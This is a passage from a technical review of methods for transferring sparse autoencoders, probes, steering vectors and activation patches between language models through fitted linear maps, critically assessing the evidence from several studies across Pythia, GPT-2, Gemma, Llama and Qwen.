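| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Unexplained variance doubles in Gemma and more than triples in the other two families. By comparison, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) deleted 30% of a Gemma 2 model's weights, then applied a published SAE for the original model, unchanged and without a map. With the gentler of two pruning methods, unexplained variance rose only from 0.267 to 0.283. Changing the model's size is evidently much more disruptive than this pruning.

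Chen and colleagues partly blame the rank limit, since the transferred SAE can only read and write within a subspace as wide as A. The last column suggests that this isn't the main problem in two of the three families. In GPT-2, the loss is 0.04 from the round trip and 0.08 from the SAE's own error on A, but 0.96 with the transferred SAE. Losses don't have to add up exactly, but a gap this large needs another cause. The most likely cause is that B's activations, once translated down, differ from the activations that the SAE learned to decompose. In Gemma, the two known losses add up to 0.80, nearly all of the transferred SAE's 0.85.

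Unexplained variance may also make an SAE look better than it is, just as a few high-variance coordinates can make a map look better. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction often holds most of the variance in the residual stream, from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They used different text and layers and did not test transferred SAEs, so their figures can't correct the 0.42 for Gemma. The error outside the dominant direction could still be considerably larger than 0.42.

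Even an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the same features are active. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, moved SAEs between copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds. Without a map, the SAEs did worse than predicting the mean at most layers, but after a fitted rotation they explained 85% to 99% of the variance. Yet the correlation between a feature's strength in one copy and in the other averaged only 0.25 to 0.44. In a tiny transformer trained on bracket sequences, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations also scored 94% to 98%. A map may therefore reconstruct activations well just by matching their covariance.

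### Using the transferred SAE as a starting point

The transferred SAE is more useful as an initialisation. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, starting either from random weights or from a transferred Pythia-70M SAE. Starting from the transferred SAE took 30% to 50% less computation to reach around 90% explained variance. This figure includes the computation for fitting the maps, which is only about 1% of a full SAE training run. The transferred features also rotated less from their starting directions during training than randomly initialised ones did, as one would expect if the maps had placed them near useful positions.

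The saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. Training that SAE takes about 8.2 × 10^16 operations, and a full run on the larger model takes 1.2 × 10^17. Halving the second run would save fewer operations than the first run uses, so the method makes sense for someone who wants SAEs for both models anyway. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps takes more computation than it saves.

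The advantage of the transferred start also seems to shrink with longer training. Chen and colleagues fitted rough curves in which reconstruction error falls as a power of computation. In Pythia, the exponent is 0.16 from scratch and 0.14 from the transferred start. In GPT-2, it is 0.15 from scratch and 0.10 from the transferred start. Training from the transferred start therefore begins with a lower error but reduces it more slowly. Features that never activate in the small model's SAE also tend to stay dead in the new one.

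Transfer between a base model and its chat version saves far more training than transfer between model sizes. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, the transferred Mistral SAE needed less than 1% of the usual training tokens.

### Probes and response language

A probe transfers the same way as an encoder row. If w is a probe direction on A, then w·T↓(h_B) is a score for B, and the corresponding direction in B's space is W↓^T w. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification datasets and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. Probes that used the whole activation were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M.

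They also tested probes that use only 1 to 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these beat probes on random features for most datasets, but did badly at classifying code and languages. When retrained on the same transferred features, they did almost as well as probes on features from B's own SAE. The features had therefore kept the relevant information, but the old probes' weights and thresholds no longer suited them.

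The steering experiment tried to make Gemma 2 answer in another language. For each of 20 languages, Chen and colleagues took the mean activation on that language's tokens, subtracted the mean on English tokens, and scaled the difference to a vector v of length 1. They then edited each activation as

h′ = h + (z̄ − h·v) v

where z̄ is the average of h·v on text in the target language. The edit sets the component along v to a fixed value and leaves the rest of the activation alone. To transfer v, they multiplied it by W↑ or W↓, rescaled it to length 1, and measured z̄ again in the receiver. The direction thus comes from the other model, but its strength still requires some text in the target language. The test used 163 prompts that do not mention a language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for six of the 20:

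| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without steering, the figure is never above 1%. The languages fall into two groups, with few in between. From 9B to 2B, six languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese) keep more than 80% of the effect of the receiver's own vector, and ten keep less than a quarter.

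In the other direction, 9B's own vectors are an unreliable baseline for judging the transferred ones. They fail for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, where the transferred vectors work well. The four native vectors, or the strengths used with them, may have been poor. The raw percentages are therefore a better guide than Chen and colleagues' score for each language, which divides the transferred effect by the native one and caps the result at 1. That score counts Romanian as a perfect transfer to 9B because the transferred vector produced one Romanian answer in 163 and the native vector produced none.

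Languages that are more common in OpenWebText transferred better. This would be expected of a map fitted on mostly English text, since squared error hardly penalises distortion in directions that vary on only a handful of tokens. But the models also saw less of the rarer languages, so their representations of those languages may be less similar. Refitting the map on multilingual text would help to separate the two explanations.

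Vectors for following instructions, such as writing in capitals, transferred less well, especially from the small model to the large one. These experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat format is the cause, because they took these vectors from the end of the prompt, after formatting tokens that were absent from the map's training data. Some of the instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy even before transfer.

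### Which features survive

To compare individual features, Chen and colleagues estimate how much each one contributes to predicting the next token by multiplying the feature's strength by the effect of its decoder direction on the logit of the token that actually follows. They compute this estimate for the original feature in A and the transferred feature in B, then correlate the two over many tokens.

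The features are also sorted into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrites a sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the subject matter. Features that activate somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, count as structural. Those that activate in only some of the six versions, such as one for geometric concepts, count as semantic.

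Structural features transfer fairly consistently, while semantic ones tend to transfer either very well or very badly. This pattern was clearest in GPT-2 and broadly similar in the other families. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width for increasingly specific concepts that smaller models lack.

How often a feature is active may explain much of this. A feature that is active on many tokens is likely to appear in all six versions whatever it represents, so the structural group contains more of the common features. Chen and colleagues point out that common features also account for more of the variance, so fitting the map favors preserving them. The map would then lose rare concepts for the same reason it loses rare languages.

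Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tested the meaning of transferred features more directly. They trained Gemma 3 27B to describe an SAE feature when its decoder direction is added to the model's activations. They then used an affine map to transfer features from smaller Gemma 3 models. A language model judged whether each description agreed with a reference explanation. On strictly filtered features, agreement was 17.4% for features from the 1B model and 32.1% for those from the 4B model, compared with 56.1% for the 27B model's own features and 1.2% before the training. The mapped directions therefore keep some of their meaning. The map may not cause the whole shortfall, because small models' features may be harder to describe. A 1B model trained to explain its own features reached only 14.7%.

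### A feature with two opposite effects

Some features matter for their function inside the model rather than for a concept they represent. Entropy features, for example, control how confident the prediction is. They write long vectors into directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. These vectors have little direct effect on which token is predicted, but they lengthen the activation, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else and the probabilities flatten out. Chen and colleagues found two such features in GPT-2 small. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, both were still strongly active and still pointed mainly into the directions that barely affect the output. This geometric evidence suggests that they keep their role, but changing the features in GPT-2 medium and measuring its confidence would be a stronger test.

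Attention deactivation features switch an attention head off by making it attend to the first token of the text, which has little effect on the output. Heads usually attend there when they have nothing useful to do. To identify a deactivation feature, Chen and colleagues removed a feature's contribution to the input of a single head and checked whether the head attended less to the first token. They found such a feature in GPT-2 small, and after transfer it had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 medium.

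The same transferred feature had the opposite effect on a different head in GPT-2 medium. Removing the feature made this head attend more to the first token, so the feature's presence switched the head on. Chen and colleagues call this somewhat mysterious. It is less surprising if we think of a feature as a vector that each later head responds to differently. GPT-2 medium has over 200 heads after the point of transfer, and a random vector of the same length might also switch some of them on and others off. Testing random vectors would be a useful control for both findings.

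A transferred feature therefore might not do what its label from the source model suggests. Adding the "deactivation" feature to GPT-2 medium's residual stream would suppress one head and activate another, and the change in the output would mix the two effects. Even if one head responds as expected, one has to measure the effect on the receiver's other heads too, or restrict the patch to that head's input, and a transferred feature that needs this check every time is not a patch primitive.

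### One family and ordinary web text

Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same family, with a shared tokenizer and the same or similar training data. The larger model was at most about 4.5 times the size of the smaller one. The maps may do worse when the difference in size is greater. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* found that circuits transferred less well as the difference in size grew, and less well within Qwen2.5 than within Llama 3. Tedeschini extended the stitching to pairs across the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, and reports that some combinations work, with losses in performance comparable to those within a family.

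The text used to fit the maps may matter more in practice. It did not include the formatting tokens that carry much of what chat training adds, so a map for a chat model should be fitted on conversations in that model's own format, including those tokens.

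## Moving steering vectors and probes between models

Steering vectors and probes are single directions, which are easier to move between models than whole activations. One reason is that most of them are averages. Take a steering vector made from n prompts that show a concept and n prompts that don't. Let h_i and g_i be the source's and the receiver's activations on prompt i, and let e_i = T(h_i) − g_i be the map's error on that prompt. Then

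W v_source = v_receiver + (average e_i with the concept) − (average e_i without it)

An error that is the same on every prompt cancels, just as the bias does. Averaging shrinks errors that vary randomly between prompts. If each has length 1, the direction has an error of length about √(2/n), which is 0.2 for n = 50. A map that translates individual activations badly can therefore translate a direction well. Averaging doesn't reduce an error tied to the concept. If the concept hardly varied in the fitting text, the map will make much the same mistake on every prompt that shows the concept, and that mistake will remain in the direction.

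The experimenter also chooses how strongly to add the direction. Least-squares maps shrink their output, but rescaling the direction to a chosen length corrects for that. Because the direction is added to the receiver's own activation and doesn't replace it, a poor direction does limited damage at low strength.

The drawback of averaging over prompts is that the resulting steering vector has no information specific to any one prompt. For example, it can push a model towards answering in German, but it can't supply the answer to a particular question.

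### Steering inside one model

Most studies compare a transferred direction with one built from the receiver's own activations. This baseline can be weak, because steering often works poorly even without a transfer. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards ten concepts with its own vectors. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 100 means every output expresses the concept, the score ranged from 17 to 51 depending only on the layer. Probes can also work poorly on the model they were built for. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, built directions that score candidate answers for correctness. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-72B's own direction raised its accuracy from 58% to 93%, while Llama-3.2-1B's lowered its accuracy from 37% to 34%. They also cite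 Braun and colleagues (2025), who found that a steering vector's reliability depends on how coherently its training examples represent the behaviour.

A further problem is that people often steer with a direction they found by probing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the best probe is generally not the best steering vector. They compare a family of directions

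w = (Σ + λI)^(-1) Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, and Σ measures how much activations vary within each group. A very large λ gives the mean difference itself. A small λ gives more weight to directions with little variation inside the groups, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

For example, suppose the group means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and that within each group the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. The mean difference is (1, 1), but the best linear probe is (1, 1/9) because the second coordinate is noisier. These directions are about 39 degrees apart. Steering along the probe would raise the first coordinate and barely change the second, although both are higher on average in text with the concept.

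Sadeghi and Becker tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally, so that no direction would seem to steer better just because it disturbed the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

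For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But when the texts used for probing and steering matched, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. A transferred vector can therefore steer better than the receiver's own vector if the receiver's was built from the wrong texts or at the wrong layer, as probably happened with some of Chen and colleagues' language vectors.

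### The transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues offer a reason why directions should transfer at all. Their Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis concerns two models with the same tokenizer and training data. It holds that there is a layer in each model, and an affine map between them, such that

h_B ≈ W h_A + b

on any text of the kind that the models trained on. They derive this from three premises:

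1. *Shared features.* There is one set of feature directions u_i, in a space wider than either model's. A text x activates feature i with strength c_i(x), which gives the sum z(x) = Σ c_i(x) u_i.
2. *Projections.* Each model holds a linear image of this space. Feature i has the direction P_A u_i in the source and P_B u_i in the receiver.
3. *Equal strengths.* Both models activate feature i equally strongly on the same text.

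The activations are then h_A = P_A z + b_A and h_B = P_B z + b_B. The pseudoinverse of P_A takes the source's activation back to the shared space, and P_B takes it on to the receiver, so

W = P_B P_A⁺

The premises don't guarantee the exact equality that Bello and colleagues state. P_A maps a wider space to a narrower one, so it loses some directions, and the pseudoinverse cannot restore them. Suppose z has three coordinates, the source keeps the first and second, and the receiver keeps the second and third. The map can then recover only the second. Exact transfer also requires the source to keep everything about z that the receiver keeps. A source smaller than the receiver will usually fail this condition unless z varies in few dimensions.

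A fitted map predicts some of the receiver's features from source features that are only correlated with them. Suppose the source's first coordinate means "about France" and the receiver's third means "in French". If the two tend to occur together in the fitting text, least squares will predict the third from the first. This reduces the error on ordinary text, but a mapped steering vector for the topic of France might make the receiver write in French.

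### How the premises hold up

Bello and colleagues test for shared features using published SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, each with 16,384 feature directions. They fit a matrix that maps the 9B directions to the 2B directions, and report a total error of about 114 (the square root of the summed squared errors). They consider this strong evidence of shared features because the error per entry is small and random matrices gave much larger errors.

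The test would probably have given an error of about 114 whether or not the models share features. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual in such dictionaries, the 2B dictionary has a total size of √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 leaves (114/128)² ≈ 79% of the squared size unexplained. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 examples would leave about 1 − 3,584/16,384 ≈ 78% unexplained even if the two dictionaries were unrelated. The random matrices may have given a larger error only because their entries were larger. The test also pairs entries by position, though nothing makes separately trained SAEs store their features in the same order.

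Other work gives better support. Murphy and Brostow compared how 1,456 words are arranged relative to each other in 23 language models from five families. Between models from different families, CKA similarity averaged 0.50 at the first block and 0.78 late in the network, compared with 0.002 with shuffled words. Armstrong and colleagues found a similarity of 0.84 halfway through the network for activations on whole prompts.

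How far this shared structure can be used depends on the layer and the text. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), rotations put the final-layer activations of five models into one space, where 91% to 93% of texts were matched to their counterparts from another model. The rotations also worked on ordinary English of unfamiliar grammatical form, but not on mathematical or logical notation, or in the middle layers, where most steering takes place. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), by Gorbett and Jana, also connects models at late layers, using an affine map fitted on 4,000 examples to feed one model's second-last layer into another's output matrix. According to Armstrong and colleagues, this preserves much of the models' behaviour, but it moves whole states and skips the receiver's earlier layers, so it provides little evidence about steering vectors.

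Projecting vectors between models assumes that a linear map is enough. Armstrong and colleagues found support for this on data similar to what the map was fitted on. A non-linear kernel map raised R² by only 0.05, and separate linear maps for different neighbourhoods of activation space predicted no better than one map for all of it. But maps fitted on one of nine subject areas had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that area and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47. One linear relation may well cover every subject, but a narrow sample of text is not enough to find it.

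The weakest premise is that matching features have equal strengths in both models. McCann compared copies of Pythia-70M that differed only in their random seed, and still found only modest correlations between the strengths of matching features. Bello and colleagues tested the premise indirectly by fitting a map from the 2B model's SAE feature strengths to the 9B model's activations. This map had a validation error of 5.44, compared with 5.94 for a map from the 2B model's activations, and was more effective for steering.

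They expected this because recovering feature strengths from an activation may lose information. But an SAE computes its feature strengths from that same activation, so they contain no extra information. The SAE does add a non-linear step, and it gives the map an input seven times as wide. The better fit suggests that applying a matrix to the raw activation is not the best available translation, which is slight evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis.

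### From Gemma 2 2B to 9B

For the steering tests, Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on 10 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection, replacing a third of it with chat data for the chat models. They say they pair layers at similar relative depth, but the maps they list connect layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger. A better pairing, such as one learned by MATCHA, might improve the results.

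In the concept test, they looked up the 2B features for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French, and used the mapped directions to steer the 9B model. In one example, the steered model continued a passage about something that "thrives on confusion" by mentioning a dog-catcher and fleas. The test compares the two kinds of map with each other, but has no random direction as a lower baseline or native 9B vector as an upper one. It therefore shows that some of the meaning transfers, but not how much.

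The multiple-choice test, which does have a native vector, uses 13 sets of questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it subscribes to deontology. For each question, the score is the logit of the answer that shows the attitude minus the logit of the other answer. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model separately with its own vector and with the mapped 2B vector, and correlated the two sets of scores at each steering strength. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

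These correlations overstate the success of the transfer. With no steering, the two sets of scores would be identical and the correlation would be 1. With weak steering, the scores mostly reflect how the model answers each question anyway, so even a random vector could produce scores that correlate strongly with those from the native vector. A low squared difference between the scores has the same problem. Subtracting each question's unsteered score first, and including random directions for comparison, would be more informative.

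Their printed formula for moving a steering vector is also wrong, because it adds the map's bias. If the code does the same, every transferred vector includes that bias, whatever behaviour it is meant to steer. An easy check is to transfer a vector of zeros, which should leave the receiving model unchanged. Bello and colleagues also report that a transferred refusal direction had about the same effect as one found in the receiving model itself.

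### A map fitted without any text

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fit their map on weights instead of activations. A model's output matrix has one row for each token, and the dot product of that row with the final activation gives the token's logit. They take the rows for the same 100,000 tokens in two models and use least squares to fit a matrix that maps one model's rows to the other's. Then they apply this matrix to steering vectors from the middle of the network.

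There is some reason to expect this to work. Adding a token's row to the final activation makes that token more likely. Since later layers add to the residual stream without replacing it, adding the row earlier should have some of the same effect. Steering vectors also tend to point towards the rows of related tokens. For example, the tokens nearest to one vector for preferring immediate rewards included "simpler" and "shorter".

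Lee and colleagues tested the method within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. In Llama 3, they moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, between the 1B, 3B and 8B models. In GPT-2, they subtracted transferred toxicity vectors while the model completed 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In most cases, the transferred vector had a similar effect to the receiving model's own vector. These tests are easier to interpret than Bello and colleagues' correlations because they measure the change in behaviour directly, but they also lack a comparison with random directions.

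The method requires output matrices with similar geometry. Gemma 2 models showed low similarity, and Lee and colleagues did not try steering them. Chen and colleagues' results for common languages show that vectors can move between Gemma 2 sizes through maps fitted on activations, so transfer does not always require this similarity.

The shortcut is probably worst in early layers. Murphy and Brostow tested a similar method across model families, fitting maps on output embeddings instead of vectors computed for the layer being steered. They measured how closely the transferred vectors' side effects on other words matched those of the receiving model's own vectors. Maps between output embeddings scored 0.68 both halfway through the network and late in it, but only 0.44 to 0.48 between a fifth and a third of the way through. At those earlier layers, maps fitted on the layer's own vectors scored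 0.85 to 0.86.

### Across families: a labelled dictionary

Models from different families usually differ in tokenizer and training data, so the transferability hypothesis as stated does not cover them, but transfer between them sometimes works. Puri and colleagues use one labelled SAE, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, as a reference for other models. To find the direction for gardening in a Llama model, they pick the Gemma features with labels about gardening and map them to the Llama model. They don't have to collect examples about gardening or train an SAE for Llama.

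They fit the maps on 500,000 short passages from The Pile. For each passage, they keep the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens, so they don't have to match tokens between models. They compare five ways of computing the map, including Procrustes and least squares without a penalty.

To see how much the transfer loses, they also built vectors from 136 to 171 generated sentences per concept, once in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and once in the Gemma dictionary, and mapped the latter. The steered model continued 32 short openings for each of ten concepts, and another language model judged whether the concept appeared. The scores are on the scale introduced above, at the best strength:

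| Llama layer | Random direction | Least squares | Procrustes | Llama's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |
| 25 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 28.4 | 34.1 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 37.8 | 38.3 |

Steering vectors transferred with Procrustes score 5.6 points below native ones on average, but far above random directions. The gap is larger at the layers where steering works best, reaching 10 points at layer 12 and 14 at layer 19. At their best layers, native vectors score 51.1 and transferred vectors score 38.4.

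Least squares may have failed because it had no penalty, rather than because only rotations can transfer. Murphy and Brostow found that ridge regression, which has a penalty, did slightly better than a rotation. Puri and colleagues regress without a penalty on 16,384 sparse features, many of which are active on very few passages, so the weights for those features may be mostly noise. In a separate test of whether the map could find the right Llama feature for a concept, least squares did well with 10,000 passages but was close to chance with 500,000.

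### Across families: words that the map has not seen

Murphy and Brostow's experiment is the best-controlled test of whether a map works beyond the concepts used to fit it. For each word, they use the Jacobian to compute the direction in the residual stream that most raises the word's score. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and they average it over many contexts. They fit a map on 6,000 words and test it on 300 others that share no stems with them, so a map fitted on "gardener" is never tested on "gardening".

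Their strictest control is a rotation with the same form and data as the real map, but fitted after shuffling which source word goes with which receiver word. The side effects of vectors moved with this control did not correlate positively with those of the receiver's own vectors. With the right pairing, the correlation late in the network was 0.72 for a rotation and 0.78 for ridge regression, somewhat lower than halfway through it.

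A rank correlation shows whether the side effects come in the right order, but not how strong they are. Murphy and Brostow measured strength when they moved vectors from language models into image classifiers that had never trained on text. The moved vectors pointed in roughly the right direction, but they were weak and not very specific. They raised the score of the intended class by 3.1 nats (units of log-odds here), compared with 13.5 for the classifier's own vectors, and related classes also got about two thirds of that rise.

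Transfer into a model that handles both images and text was much more precise. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-2B a picture made of two dog photos and added a mapped vector for another object minus "dog" to one half. In 92% of tests, the model then named the new object in that half only. The model's own vector worked in 100% of tests, and a shuffled rotation worked in none. A random direction strong enough to disrupt the model would not make it name the new object in the right half, so the effect depends on what the vector contains. The tests used only 12 kinds of object, and the model's training on paired images and text may have made the transfer easier.

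### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker moved both kinds of direction between the same three models, which come from different families. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral passages and carried steering vectors forward through the map. Probes went through the transpose of the reverse map, as in Chen and colleagues' method. (With a rotation, the two rules give the same vector.)

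Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiver's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Probes also transferred better for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question correctly. They kept 89% to 96% of their performance. On uncertain errors, steering towards "unknown" with transferred vectors added 30% to 79% as many admissions of not knowing as steering with the receiver's own vectors.

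Part of the difference comes from the measures. The native probes are nearly perfect, and AUC changes little near its maximum. When the separation between the two groups is measured in standard deviations, the probes keep 65% to 79% of it. In 9 of the 12 cases, this is still more than the steering vectors keep. Under the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases are inconclusive.

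The result is still in the expected direction, because probing works with a less accurate map than steering needs. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than the models. The maps' R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the text used to test the concepts.

### The text that the map needs

Armstrong and colleagues directly tested the effect of the fitting text on all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, which come from five families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used ridge regressions to map directions for answer correctness and sentiment between the models. For correctness, the table shows the transferred direction's improvement over the model's unaided answers as a share of the native direction's improvement. A negative figure means that the transferred direction did worse than the unaided answers.

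| Fitting text | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: a random source direction, mapped | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
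| The receiver's own direction | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but these didn't help much because the correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer, and the fitting text contained only questions. The format of the fitting text therefore matters as well as its subject. A refusal direction also transferred once the fitting text included suitable prompts, equally well within and across model families.

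They explain the pattern with a coverage score. Ridge regression multiplies the part of a source direction that lies along each axis of the fitting data by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the singular value for that axis. This factor is close to 1 where the data varies a lot and 0 where it doesn't vary. The coverage score c is the direction's length after this shrinkage divided by its length before. If the models are linearly related on the relevant text, the angle θ between the expected transferred and native directions satisfies

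sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the direction. Take a direction with equal parts along a well-covered axis and an axis with no variation. Its coverage is √½ ≈ 0.71, and with κ = 1 the transferred direction can be up to 45 degrees off. For ARC, adding the task prompts raised average coverage from 0.58 to 0.83, which lowers the bound at κ = 1 from about 55 degrees to 34.

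Coverage needs no labels from the receiver, so one can compute it before trusting a transfer. Over all pairs and maps, its rank correlation with transfer success was about 0.7 for correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Coverage can't identify the best source model for a given fitting text, because κ differs between pairs and is unknown in advance.

Poor coverage might explain some of the negative results in the literature, though nobody has checked. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) used ridge regression to map a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

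Agarwal (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that steering had its intended effect in 71.0% of cases with transferred vectors, 68.0% with native ones and 65.7% in the baseline. The difference between transferred and native vectors was not statistically significant. Because native steering was only 2.3 points above the baseline, the test could hardly have distinguished a good map from a useless one. A different approach, which Puri and colleagues attribute to Huang and colleagues (2025), fits the linear map on small sets of contrasting examples. This should cover the concept by design, but it requires such examples for each concept.

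Even a successful transfer may save little work. Armstrong and colleagues found that the transferred ARC direction performed about as well as one built in the receiver from 25 labelled questions. Fitting the map used unlabelled prompts from 200 questions. A direction built in the receiver from the same questions with labels recovered 109% of the native improvement, compared with 88% for the transferred one. Transfer looks more useful when labels are very scarce. A sentiment probe transferred through a map whose fitting data included 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the receiver from 10 labelled reviews.

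## Replacing an activation with a translated one

A replacement patch needs a better map than a steering vector does, because errors can't average out over prompts and the patch overwrites the receiver's own activation. In two 2026 studies that tested such patches, maps that fitted well mostly failed when the translated activations were put into the receiver.

### From Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M

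Zhang and Xin used a linear map to translate activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, then replaced the activations at layer 16 of Pythia-410M with the result across the whole prompt. Both layers are two thirds of the way through their models, and they fixed this choice before the final runs. The map's output closely matched Pythia-410M's own activations, scaled to length 1, with a cosine of 0.97 and an R² of 0.88.

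The test used 396 multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from a passage in the prompt. Pythia-410M wrote up to 64 tokens per question, and an answer counted as right if it contained the correct word or phrase anywhere. Most of the figures for translated activations are averages over three runs.

| Activations at the receiver's layer 16 | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Native, no intervention | 8.84% |
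| Native, written back through the hook | 8.84% |
| Native plus a small translated vector | 9.26% |
| Blend with a weight of 0.30 on the translated activation | 4.88% |
| Translated | 0.25% |
| Translated, rescaled to the native length | 0.76% |
| Translated, from a different question | 0.59% |
| All zeros | 0.25% |
| Random, with the native length | 0.00% |

Replacing the activation with a translated one cut the number of right answers from 35 to 1, and rescaling raised it only to 3. Adding a small translated vector made no clear difference (a gain of 0.42 points, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to +1.26). This was a weak test, because at a strength of 0.01 the added vector was at most about 1% as long as the activation it was added to.

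A gain was unlikely because both models read the same passage and question, so Pythia-160M had no information that the larger Pythia-410M lacked. When Pythia-160M wrote a text about the passage and Pythia-410M answered from that text, the score was 8.33%, so communicating through text didn't help either. The lack of a gain is therefore little evidence about learned maps, but the collapse under replacement is more informative because it shows that the patch harmed Pythia-410M's performance.

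The low baseline makes it harder to tell what exactly the patch damaged. No output in any condition matched the correct answer exactly. Zhang and Xin also audited 65 outputs that contained the correct answer as a string of letters. Only 5 gave it as the answer, all from the condition where Pythia-160M passed on text. Another 29 only mentioned the right word, and the other 31 matched by a coincidence of spelling, which the stricter scoring in the table is meant to exclude. Much of the 8.84% may therefore be passing mentions, in which case the collapse mainly shows that the patched model stopped writing about the passage.

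### The room that a cosine of 0.97 leaves

A cosine of 0.97 sounds too good for such a collapse. But a cosine c leaves an error at right angles to the target of √(1 − c²) times its length, and for the measured value of 0.9735 this is

√(1 − 0.9735²) = √0.0523 ≈ 0.23

or 23% of the length. A native activation in Pythia-410M has an average length of 68.70, so after rescaling the error is about 16 units long.

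Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt-specific part of each activation is perpendicular to the part all prompts share and has 23% of the activation's total length. A map that returned only the shared part would then produce exactly the measured cosine while transferring no information about the prompt.

The R² of 0.88 rules out that extreme case but leaves 12% of the variance unexplained. Activations in a prompt vary for many reasons, such as which word the model has just read and where that word stands. Suppose these account for 90% of the variance and the model's progress towards the answer accounts for 10%. A map could then reach 0.88 while capturing none of that progress. These percentages are hypothetical, and Zhang and Xin did not measure the real ones. The example shows only that their scores are compatible with a map that loses the information the answer depends on.

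### Length, direction and the floor

Without rescaling, the patch scored the same as one of all zeros, which makes sense given how short the translated vectors were. Zhang and Xin trained the map to predict activations of length 1, and its outputs had an average length of 0.85, about 80 times too short. Pythia normalises the residual stream before each layer, so the next layer probably still received the translated vector at an ordinary scale. But that layer then added an output of ordinary size to the stream, which would have been much larger than the translated vector and left little trace of it for later layers.

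Since rescaling gained only half a point, Zhang and Xin conclude that length matters little and that the remaining error in direction or distribution matters more. The second conclusion is reasonable, because a patch with the right length still failed. The first doesn't follow, because if wrong length and wrong direction are each enough to break the receiver, fixing either one alone will hardly help. Shrinking the receiver's native activations to a length of 0.85 and writing them back would test length by itself.

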